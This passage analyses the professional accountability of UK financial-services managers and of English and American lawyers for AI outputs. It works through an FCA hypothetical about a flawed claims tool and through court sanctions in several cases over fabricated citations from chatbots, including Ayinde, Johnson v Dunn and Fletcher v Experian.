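The FCA gave its main reply to the Treasury Committee on 19 October 2026. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement", collects examples from the regulator's contact with firms, its supervision and the programmes in which it helps firms test AI. The Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel groups the examples into three areas: customers' interests, including those of vulnerable customers; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep services running through disruption. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to expect closer supervision.

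The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on the companies that provide AI, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The PRA had used a similar phrase, "undue reliance", about TSB and SABIS. A manager who accepts a vendor's assurances about a model without further checks would therefore struggle to claim that the regulators gave no warning.

The FCA had raised expectations for the paper. In June, the trade publication FOW (2026) quoted Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy team, as saying that the paper needed to "answer the most urgent questions". The FCA was then discussing with firms how they oversee AI systems, monitor outcomes and explain decisions.

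David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His opinion piece for Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), ran under a headline about an "accountability gap" for senior management.

Some of this complaint is hard to avoid with this format, because examples of good and poor practice mark two ends of a range, and a manager facing a penalty needs to know where the minimum lies between them. Suppose one firm retests a model after every update and another never retests it. The better practice is obvious, but a manager who retests every quarter learns little from either example. The examples do have some practical value, because a manager who copied a good one closely could probably rely on the FCA's undertaking about conduct in line with its guidance.

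On 24 November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA issued a reminder about senior managers' obligations and also warned, as Professional Adviser reported, that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

The senior managers regime applies only to firms that the regulators authorise. If a bank's AI agent moves a customer's savings into the wrong account, a named manager at the bank may have to explain what steps they took. If the customer's general-purpose assistant gives bad advice, and the company behind it is not carrying on a regulated activity, there may be no senior manager who has to answer for it. Mills found that 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, often without realising that the usual routes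 to redress will not apply.

### The case for leaving the standard flexible

The FCA has deliberately avoided writing detailed rules for AI. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told the Treasury Committee that it did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*. In the January speech, Mills defended a technology-neutral standard based on outcomes, arguing that it lets both firms and the regulator adapt.

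The speed of change in AI supports a flexible test. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, between starting work in late 2025 and publishing in July. If the FCA had required firms in 2024 to validate every model quarterly, a firm that updates its model weekly could now comply while leaving about 12 of every 13 versions untested. Its manager might also be able to use the rule as a defence. A flexible test lets the regulator decide that quarterly validation was reasonable for one tool and far too infrequent for another.

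Firms wanted Mills to help them interpret the present regime, which is a more modest request than asking for a rulebook. The FCA could do more to provide that help. It could publish worked cases, each specifying a tool, a volume of decisions, an error rate and a set of checks, and say whether it would regard those checks as enough. This would give managers a benchmark while leaving room for judgement in other cases.

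The present approach also exposes individual managers to the risk of an unclear standard. A bank can absorb a fine for misjudging the standard, but a manager can lose their career. A rational manager may well spend an extra hour on minutes and attestations rather than on checks, because records help under almost any reading of the test, while a check helps only if it is the one the regulator had in mind. More specific guidance would weaken that incentive if it specified checks, and strengthen it if it specified documents.

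### A tool that fails badly in one case in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard's hypothetical tests the standard better than anything in the official publications. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in testing and made decisions much faster in a pilot. Advisers warn that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody can yet remove. The firm adds imperfect safeguards. Once the tool is live, the average time to a decision falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and they suffer serious harm.

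The law firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not "personally culpable", but concedes that the matter is arguable. The FCA uses that term in its guidance on the conduct rules, and looks at whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard.

Much counts in the manager's favour. They had test results, took advice and acted on it, and the regulators have promised not to judge with hindsight. The manager approved the tool deliberately, but approving a tool with a known risk is different from deliberately breaking a rule, and firms routinely approve imperfect systems. Refusing the tool would also have harmed people. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 insurance claims a year. Without the tool, 9,500 people, some with leaking roofs, would have waited about four weeks longer for the same answer.

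The case against the manager begins with the pilot. If a tool fails badly in 5% of cases, a pilot of 100 representative cases, properly checked, would show five failures on average and has a better than 99% chance of showing at least one. This tool tested well, perhaps because the pilot measured speed and nobody checked whether the decisions were right, because it covered only simple claims, or because the vendor changed the model afterwards. The manager could have discovered either of the first two problems by asking what the pilot had measured and on which cases. A later model change is a better excuse for the approval, but it raises the question of who retested the tool.

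The 500 customers whom the tool harmed could still object, however good the average result. The conduct rules require senior managers, like other staff, to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies. If the failures fell mostly on people with unusual circumstances, such as those who communicate through a carer, the firm would be giving most customers faster service while harming those it should have taken particular care over. The 95% figure doesn't show whether this happened, but a manager could find out by asking for the results by type of customer.

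Under Hand's formula, the question is whether the manager left out a precaution that was worth its cost, not whether the tool was good overall. Say the tool rejects 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and 300 of its 500 bad failures are wrongful rejections that cost the customer £2,000 each. Human review of every rejection, at £15 each, would cost £30,000. If the reviewers caught only half of the wrongful ones, they would save customers £300,000, and most people would still get their answer within days. On these numbers the manager should have kept a human check on rejections, even though the tool as a whole may well have been worth having. If the failures had no pattern and reviewers could not recognise them, the same check would waste money.

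The manager's actions after launch may matter more than the approval. Five hundred failures a year is nearly ten a week, so a manager who received properly checked samples would probably have learned of the problem within the first few weeks. They could then have paused the tool, narrowed its use or sent doubtful claims back to staff. Leaving the tool running unchanged for a year because handling times looked excellent would be very hard to defend as reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard tells managers to respond quickly when problems emerge.

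On the facts given in the example, the approval is defensible if the pilot examined the quality of decisions on realistic cases. Most real disputes would depend on facts the example leaves out. Addleshaw Goddard is right that close examination of a proprietary model may be impossible, but a manager can still compare 100 of its decisions with what experienced staff would have done.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

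Regulators in other financial centres also tend to assign responsibility for AI to existing senior roles. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, the closest to the British one, requires named executives at banks, insurers and pension funds to take reasonable steps to prevent certain failures. Firms must make one of these executives responsible for information technology. An executive who breaches the duty can lose deferred pay or face disqualification.

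Singapore relies more on guidelines. The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would make the board and senior management responsible for oversight. Under the proposals, it would also expect firms to keep an inventory of where they use AI and to match controls to the importance of each use.

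Hong Kong's securities regulator requires firms to name a manager in charge of each core function, including information technology. Its 2024 circular on generative AI treats investment advice and research as high-risk uses. For those uses, the regulator goes further than the FCA and expects a person to check each output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. A manager can know whether staff are doing these checks. They would be expensive for a firm that wanted AI to answer thousands of clients a day, which may be the main reason to require them only for high-risk uses.

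### Enforcement so far

No published UK case appears to have penalised a senior manager over the use of AI. Addleshaw Goddard says most existing enforcement decisions predate AI, so managers have to reason by analogy from cases about other kinds of system.

This could change fairly soon. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that the FCA is preparing supervisory and enforcement action over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. But most supervisory work ends in a request to fix something and never reaches a named individual. Investigations that do can take years. The PRA, for example, fined Abarca five years after the TSB migration. On that timetable, a manager who approves an AI tool today might not find out until 2031 whether the checks were enough.

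## Ayinde v Haringey: the English lawyer's duty to check AI research

English lawyers have a firmer rule than bank managers. If they use AI for legal research, they must check the results against an authoritative source before using them in their work. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson held this in the High Court on 6 June 2025, when they decided two cases about invented case law in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They sat under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 case, which is the court's power to police the conduct of lawyers who appear before it.

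### Five cases that nobody could find

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had serious kidney disease. In 2024 he took the London Borough of Haringey to court for failing to house him while it reviewed his case. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised the paralegal on the case. Solicitors in England often hire a barrister to draft legal arguments, and the law centre hired Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (one still in training). She wrote and signed the grounds of the claim.

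The grounds cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, El Gendi v Camden, had the citation number of a case about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide temporary housing during a review, although the subsection she cited only permits this.

In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that nobody there could find the five cases. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times and never got them. On 5 March it sent the council a reply, drafted by Forey, that dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. Amadigwe had approved the draft, asking only that "I" and "me" become "we".

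The council applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs they needlessly caused. Mr Justice Ritchie decided the application in April, in an earlier High Court ruling of the same name, *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Forey told him that she kept copies of cases in a box, along with a list summarising them, and had dragged El Gendi from the list into the document. Ritchie rejected this because El Gendi does not exist, so she could not have photocopied it. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and cut the sum the council owed for her drafting from £1,500 to £500. He made no finding on whether she had used AI because she had not given sworn evidence.

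Ayinde probably did not need the invented cases. Ritchie thought Ayinde's medical evidence was strong, and the council had broken so many court directions that it lost the right to defend the claim.

When the matter reached Sharp and Johnson, Forey still denied using AI tools for research, but said she might have read AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. She had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not produce it. The judges found that she had given no coherent explanation.

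### The client who did the research

In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement to try to overturn a procedural order. A court assistant listed 45 citations in their statements and letters. Eighteen of these were to cases that did not exist, and many of the genuine cases did not contain the words quoted or did not support the point. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

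Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using public AI tools and other online sources, and he tried to take all the blame. Hussain admitted that he had relied on it without checking. Hussain's barrister conceded that a client's research was the last thing a solicitor should rely on, and the judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had depended on his client for legal research.

| Lawyer | Part in the case | Outcome |
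|---|---|---|
| Sarah Forey, pupil barrister | Wrote the grounds that cited five invented cases | £2,000 in costs and a referral to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers |
| Victor Amadigwe, solicitor | Supervised the file and approved the reply to the council | Referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA); his law centre also had to pay £2,000 |
| Paralegal at the law centre | Chased Forey for copies and followed instructions | Cleared of any fault |
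| Abid Hussain, solicitor | Filed his client's research unchecked | Referral to the SRA, to which he had already reported himself |
| Barrister who advised in Al-Haroun | Saw the papers and advised against the application | No referral, because he had not put the material before the court |

### Why nobody faced contempt proceedings

Contempt of court can lead to two years in prison. The lawyer must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Hussain plainly did not know that the material was false, because a solicitor trying to deceive Dias would be very unlikely to cite to her a decision that she had never made.

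Forey's conduct met the threshold for starting contempt proceedings. The judges could see only two explanations, either of which would be a contempt: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and then untruthfully denied it in a witness statement.

The judges still decided against proceedings. Some of the disputed facts would have been hard to settle in a summary hearing, and in a case against Forey alone they could not have examined the roles of the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. She was very junior, apparently doing work beyond her ability, and already faced public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. The judges said their main concern was that lawyers understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and they warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

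In practice, contempt is mostly a sanction for dishonesty. A lawyer who only failed to check is more likely to face a lesser sanction, such as a wasted costs order, which a judge can make for negligence. The judges said that when a lawyer puts false citations before a court, referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate, and public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

### What the lawyer must check

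Lawyers must check that the research is accurate, not only that the cases it cites exist. The judges also warned about confident statements that are untrue and about invented quotations from real judgments. Lawyers must check the research against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, the National Archives database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. They must do this before using the research in professional work, including advice to clients that never reaches a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

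This check requires tracing the output to its source, and the judges would not accept better prompting as a substitute. A tax tribunal had suggested ways to reduce the danger, including telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure and asking it about the weaknesses in the user's case. Sharp and Johnson did not think those two steps materially reduced the risk.

An experiment in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) supports them. An immigration adviser had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, Horleston. The tribunal's judges asked Google's AI about it several times in slightly different words, and its answers listed different panels of judges, all plausible for the Court of Appeal at the time. Someone who used the same tool to check the citation could easily have believed the case was real.

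Tracing a citation takes little time or money. The National Archives database is free, so the judges gave almost no weight to Forey's argument that her chambers (the group of barristers she worked in) might have lacked subscriptions. In Al-Haroun, a claim for £89.4 million, looking up all 45 citations at five minutes each would have taken less than four hours.

The duty also applies however good a tool's record is. Judges have to be able to rely on what lawyers tell them without looking up every case themselves, and a lawyer who checks only a sample leaves the rest of that work to the court. If the opponent's wasted costs were the only harm, Hand's formula might eventually excuse a lawyer with a good enough tool from checking. Ritchie put the council's wasted costs at £4,000. Suppose a lawyer's time costs £240 an hour and looking up one citation takes five minutes, or £20. The formula would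 then require the check only when the chance of a fake was above 1 in 200.

### Is AI like a trainee?

Sharp and Johnson said that a lawyer's responsibility for AI research is no different from responsibility for the work of a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister, or for information from an internet search. The SRA's rules already make solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf, so AI required no new rule, and a lawyer cannot blame the tool for a mistake. The Upper Tribunal took the same view, saying it was "neither here nor there" whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted a false citation.

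The comparison with supervising a trainee is less helpful on how to check AI research, because supervisors rely on knowing how trainees go wrong. A trainee may misread a judgment or miss a later one that changed the law, but hardly ever makes one up, and doing so would be dishonest, not just careless. A supervisor can therefore usually assume that the cases exist and concentrate on what the trainee made of them. The supervisor can also ask whether the trainee read the whole judgment, and check less closely as the trainee proves reliable.

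None of this works well for a language model. The High Court explained in a footnote that such tools produce text by predicting which words come next, based on patterns in their training data. A false citation comes out of the same process as a true one and is worded just as confidently. A supervisor who treats the tool like a good trainee will therefore tend to skip the most basic check, whether the cited cases exist, because trainees seldom get that wrong.

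The law centre made this kind of mistake about a person. Its staff did not check barristers' citations because it had never occurred to Amadigwe that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. That was a fair assumption for most of the profession's history. Now any junior might have taken a paragraph from a chatbot, knowingly or not, so a supervisor has to look for AI errors in a junior's work. The internet search is the better of the two comparisons, because a careful lawyer already treats an unfamiliar web page as a lead to check, not as research to rely on.

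The tribunal also said that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own, because the supervisor also fails to help the junior develop. That makes sense for trainees, but a lawyer who typed the question into a chatbot knows where the answer came from, while the supervisor may not.

### What heads of chambers and managing partners must do

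The judges in Ayinde also placed a duty on people who lead firms and chambers, who must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and complies with their professional duties when using AI. The judges said the court would ask at future Hamid hearings whether leaders had done so.

No managing partner can guarantee that everybody complies, and the judges did not list the measures they had in mind. But they said the regulators' guidance was insufficient on its own, so a leader who only forwards it to staff has probably not done enough.

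The second case in the Upper Tribunal's decision better shows what a court will ask. Zubair Rasheed, the compliance officer of a small firm, said that a junior caseworker, who turned out to be his brother, had drafted grounds with four false or badly mistaken citations. One was to a real decision by the judge who read the papers, but the citation was wrong and the judge did not recognise the description of the case. Rasheed said that staff at the firm had no way to use AI. The tribunal pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, and found that Rasheed had not warned his staff about it.

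Rasheed also could not show who had worked on the case. He offered a spreadsheet, but the case was not on it, and he gave several inconsistent accounts of when somebody had deleted the entry. He did not know how many other files his brother had worked on. The tribunal referred Rasheed to the SRA.

If a firm records who drafted each document, then when it discovers one false citation it can find the other documents that may need checking. Rasheed's firm could not do that reliably, so clients in other cases may unknowingly have false citations in their papers.

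*Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), in the County Court at Dudley, shows that training taken just before a hearing does not count for much. A firm had filed a paralegal's unchecked research in an appeal over a small claim. Its director and the consultant solicitor who ran the case both produced certificates from an Open University course, "Understanding Generative AI", dated four days before the April hearing. The judge gave them some credit for trying to learn, but still referred both to the SRA and criticised the firm's management. The director accepted that the safeguards and training should have come earlier.

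Amadigwe responded more practically by telling staff to check every citation that a barrister gave them. The immigration adviser who cited Horleston banned AI from his firm, which is difficult to enforce when search engines offer AI answers. He also promised to check cases against a public database, which would catch a fake from any source. A managing partner could show that an instruction to check citations works by having someone trace every citation in a few filed documents each month. A log of the errors found, and of what the firm did about them, would be much better evidence than a signed policy.

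### Referrals since Ayinde

Judges have become less willing to accept an apology without taking further action. In April 2025, before the Ayinde judgment, a county court judge found that Forey had cited non-existent cases in another matter. He accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and did not refer her. By the end of that year, the Upper Tribunal had seen a considerable increase in fictitious citations and had changed its judicial review claim form to require a lawyer to sign a statement that every case cited exists, can be found under the citation given and supports the point it is cited for. Anyone who signs when a cited case is false should ordinarily expect a referral.

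Ignorance was only a partial excuse for a barrister named Rahman, who cited a false case from ChatGPT. According to EIN, an immigration law website, he insisted that the case was genuine because ChatGPT had confirmed it. The tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, honesty or competence. But Smulian reports in *Barrister referred to Bar Standards Board for using false AI-derived precedent* that the tribunal also found he had not known ChatGPT could invent cases, so it ruled out contempt proceedings and a police investigation and referred him to the Bar Standards Board.

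That excuse is becoming harder to believe. The Dudley judge said that every lawyer should have known about Ayinde by the time the firm filed its documents in late 2025. Contempt still depends on what the lawyer believed, so a lawyer who really had missed all the warnings could escape it even now. Ignorance would not protect the same lawyer from a referral, which starts an investigation and leaves the regulator to decide whether to impose a sanction. In its commentary *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the law firm CMS reads a later High Court ruling as extending the risk of a misconduct referral to any lawyer connected with bogus authorities, whether or not the document names them or anyone paid them.

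### Whether lawyers should declare that they used AI

Some American judges require lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, considered a similar rule and decided against it. In the consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), the Council's working group proposed that pleadings and written arguments should need no declaration if they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them.

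The group's reasons were practical. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be hard to say when a lawyer has used it. A declaration could also lead to more questions and delay, and naming the tool might suggest that the lawyer was no longer fully responsible for the work.

The final report in October kept to this position. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, it made 15 recommendations and rejected any general duty for lawyers to identify their AI tools. But it asked for a new practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that this would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility.

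Stricter rules would apply to evidence. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because a court wants their own words. Experts could use AI, but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence.

The council was probably right about lawyers. If a barrister declares that AI helped with an argument, the judge still doesn't know whether the barrister opened the cases. But the judge may not learn much from a name on a document either. Rasheed told the tribunal that a colleague, whom he could not identify, had signed the claim form in his name. In the Dudley case, both solicitors said the firm's software had automatically put the director's name on the written argument. The judge struggled to accept this, but if it was true, the document carried the name of someone who had never read it.

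The Upper Tribunal's new form is a better model because the lawyer who signs it vouches for the result of a check. Lawyers could still come to sign it without thinking, but anyone can test what they signed by opening the cases.

### Real cases and wrong reasoning

All the cases cited in Dudley seemed to exist, but some had the wrong citation numbers and none was relevant to the point it was cited for. The judge gave the cases' existence as one of his reasons for not pursuing contempt or a Hamid referral, but he still thought the failings serious enough to involve the SRA. Lawyers therefore need to do more than confirm that a case exists.

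Simply reading the documents would have exposed some of the problems. One had the placeholder "[ref]" where a page number should have been. Another contained the phrase "your client was a litigant in person", apparently addressed to the lawyer rather than the court.

Forey's mistake about the Housing Act was harder to spot. The section is real and deals with temporary housing during a review, so a quick look would have seemed to confirm what she wrote. A lawyer had to read closely enough to notice the word "may". The duty to check accuracy covers this mistake, and the third part of the Upper Tribunal's statement would also cover it if it concerned a case.

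The duty becomes much less clear when every citation is sound but the argument is still wrong. Suppose an AI tool drafts a tenant's appeal and cites six real cases, each of which supports the sentence it follows. It leaves out a seventh, a recent Court of Appeal decision that limits the other six. A solicitor who checks all six citations will find nothing wrong and can truthfully sign the tribunal's form. Solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of, but this solicitor doesn't know about the seventh. They would probably have found it if they had done the research themselves.

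The general rules on legal argument don't specify how much of an AI tool's reasoning a competent solicitor has to redo. Solicitors may put forward only arguments that are "properly arguable". That bar is low because every contested point of law has a losing side, and courts need to hear both sides. Solicitors must also provide a competent service, and a client who loses because of poor research may be able to sue for negligence. The Civil Justice Council noted that biases from a model's training data may be harder to identify than invented cases, but it suggested no particular check for them.

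The amount of review should depend on the stakes. For a routine application, reading the cited passages and searching once for later decisions is probably enough. In a claim the size of Al-Haroun's, a solicitor who had not independently researched the main legal question would struggle to call the work competent, even if every citation were correct. No English court seems to have decided when independent research is required, and cases that force a decision may be slow to arrive. An opponent can show in minutes that a cited case does not exist, but an AI-generated argument that overlooks a recent decision looks much like a lawyer's ordinary oversight.

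## Rule 11: reasonable inquiry by American lawyers

Rule 11, the federal rule on signing court filings, is a much older American counterpart to the duty that English judges spelled out in 2025. By signing, a lawyer certifies that, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but judges have applied it as it stands to lawyers' use of chatbots.

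### What the signature certifies

Before 1983, a lawyer who sincerely believed in a filing faced little risk of sanctions under Rule 11. The committee that drafts the federal rules decided that this subjective standard was not working and replaced it with an objective one. In Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the objective standard and held that clients who sign a paper have the same personal duty. Judges look at what the signer did before filing, so an argument that later turns out to be right does not excuse a failure to inquire.

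The phrase "under the circumstances" leaves room for judgement, since a lawyer with one day to answer an urgent motion can't research it as thoroughly as one with a month. But opening a case takes minutes, and it is hard to think of a circumstance that would excuse citing one without looking at it.

Paying for a specialist legal product makes little difference. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI research tools that look up real legal documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. At 17%, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination, if the errors were independent. Tools have improved since then, but the error rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand to bring that chance below 1%.

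### From the signer to the firm

In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use Rule 11 to punish the lawyer who signed a paper but not that lawyer's firm. The Court said the rule was meant to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A lawyer who can't pass the penalty to the firm has a strong reason to read the paper before signing it. But the firm had no stake under Rule 11 in whether its lawyers checked their work.

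The rules committee reversed that part of the decision in 1993. A judge may now sanction any lawyer, firm or party that broke the rule or is responsible for the breach, and must hold a firm jointly responsible for breaches by its lawyers and employees unless there are "exceptional circumstances". The sanction can go no further than needed to deter a repeat by the same lawyer or others in a similar position.

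The 1993 committee wanted lawyers to "stop-and-think" before making a claim, and it extended their duty beyond signing. A lawyer who learns that an argument has no merit breaks the rule by continuing to press it. The committee also made a change that became important in 2025. It removed discovery motions from Rule 11 (discovery is the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other) because separate rules covered them.

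### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known AI case came in 2023, when lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited seven cases ChatGPT had made up. One, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, listed a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel. The lawyers kept defending the cases after their opponent reported that they did not exist, and Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's explanation of why Rule 11 applied: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

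### Johnson v. Dunn: five names on two motions

Two years later a large firm, Butler Snow, made the same mistake. It was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner, Jefferson Dunn, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 its lawyers filed two routine discovery motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and the other to make him answer questions and hand over documents. Johnson's lawyers could not match five of the citations to any case that supported the point. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama set out in unusual detail who had done what.

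William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his two supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two fairly uncontroversial points and added the results without looking them up. Cranford read these additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he didn't normally check citations a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, never read the first motion. Because Reeves had already reviewed the second, Lunsford skimmed it, concentrating on the facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes.

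Lunsford explained that in his group, whoever added a case was expected to make sure it was accurate. This can work among careful people, but it meant that nobody else looked at citations that a senior lawyer added late, and those were the ones Reeves had taken from ChatGPT.

Manasco could not use Rule 11, because the 1993 exclusion covers discovery motions like these. The discovery rules did not cover false statements of law either, which she thought was an accident of drafting. Alabama's ethics rule forbids only knowing falsehoods, and Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used AI. That left the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent, and simple recklessness is not enough. Under Rule 11, an honest lawyer can be in breach for failing to check, and Manasco called Cranford's conduct a textbook example.

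She found that the conduct of all three met the higher standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and from his own firm. Cranford could have exposed the problem with a spot check. Lunsford was responsible for all the state's prison cases at the firm, yet he had neither checked the motions nor asked anyone else to. He had also tried to get out of the hearing within hours of learning about the accusation.

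Two other lawyers' names appeared on the motions, but Manasco sanctioned neither. Daniel Chism had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them and supervised nobody. Cranford had put Lynette Potter's name on one motion by mistake, and she knew nothing about the motions. A printed name was therefore not enough for a sanction. Lunsford's name counted against him because he had let Cranford use it and had authority over the work.

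Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not fine anyone. She also made them give a copy of her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. Butler Snow had pointed out that the corrected motions cited real cases for the same legal points. Manasco called that luck and refused to give credit for it, because lighter sanctions would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations. Reeves was one of those lawyers, and they probably have the least patience for looking up a case that only confirms what they think.

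### How much the firm's AI policy counted

In June 2023, Butler Snow's general counsel warned all the firm's lawyers that a language model's output could look perfectly researched and still be entirely wrong. Anyone using one for research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to check the results fully by traditional methods.

Manasco counted the policy in Butler Snow's favor. She found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct, and released the firm. But she treated the same warnings as a reason to call Reeves's conduct "recklessness in the extreme". Artigliere (2025), a retired judge, points out in his commentary *When AI Policies Fail* that the firm also had an AI committee and had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020, so a shortage of money or staff doesn't explain what happened.

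The policy was a weak control, though, because it depended on the person using the tool to ask permission and then check. Lunsford said he had never received a request to use ChatGPT, which could mean that nobody was using it or that nobody was asking. It was only after the scandal that Butler Snow began requiring someone to confirm, before any filing, that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. That check would have caught Reeves's citations even if nobody knew where they came from.

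Afterward, the firm paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to have 28 lawyers check more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings. They found no other fabrications, which was one of Manasco's reasons for not suspending the three lawyers from practice in her court.

A 2026 Delaware case had a similar outcome under the state's own Rule 11, which has almost identical wording. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief containing invented quotations and said he had relied on a paralegal's review. Will (2026), in *Leiske v. Kidd*, replied that a lawyer cannot meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone on an AI program. Rollo's corrected brief had made things worse by removing the quotation marks but keeping the false descriptions of the cases.

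Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, adds that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of an AI search tool, which he had used to help draft and condense arguments. Even when the lawyer has already chosen the cases, a model that rewrites a paragraph can change a judge's words quoted in it, so a lawyer who uses AI only to edit still has to compare every quotation with the original afterwards.

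In July Will asked the firm to show any exceptional circumstances that would excuse it from joint responsibility. In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, according to Brinsa. If a policy and a training course are enough, most large firms could be excused, because most have both.

In her July order, Will was stricter about evidence and asked Rollo questions that a policy could not answer well: who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, whether any lawyer had checked the cited text, and whether he had personally read the cases before filing the correction.

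### When one lawyer drafts and another files

In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a federal court in California ordered the plaintiff's law firms to pay the defendants $31,100 in fees and costs. Cases with more than one firm raise the question of how far a lawyer who receives a finished draft can trust its author.

Manasco cited two other 2025 cases in which lawyers had not checked the filings at all. In Versant Funding v. Teras, a Florida judge sanctioned local counsel, a lawyer who files papers in a nearby court for colleagues based elsewhere. He had played no part in the AI-assisted drafting but had filed the result without checking it. In Wadsworth v. Walmart, a judge in Wyoming sanctioned lawyers who had let a colleague sign for them and had not received the motions before they were filed.

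Another judge was more lenient in late 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Judges seem to agree that the lawyer who files a brief must check it, but differ on how far receiving the draft late excuses not doing so.

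The receiving lawyer is in a better position than Abarca was with SABIS's letter, because the lawyer can open every case cited in the brief without knowing who wrote it or which tool they used. If the draft arrives an hour before the deadline, asking the court for another day is safer than filing the draft unchecked.

Stanford CIS found that solo practitioners and small firms predominated in a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers, so cases about large firms and chains of counsel are instructive but not typical. A solo practitioner has no AI committee and no colleague to do a second check. Meeting the duty therefore depends on whether that one busy lawyer opens the cited cases.

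### Fletcher v. Experian: real cases, false quotations

Rule 11 governs federal trial courts. The appeals courts have their own rules, which require much the same thing. Elrod (2026) wrote the opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The appeal concerned Rule 11 sanctions that a trial judge had imposed on a lawyer and his firm for suing without properly investigating their client's claims. Heather Hersh, from the same firm, filed a reply brief in which the appeal judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the errors were false quotations attributed to real cases. The brief also described one earlier decision as reversing a sanctions award when it had upheld one. A reviewer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed nearly all of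 these errors.

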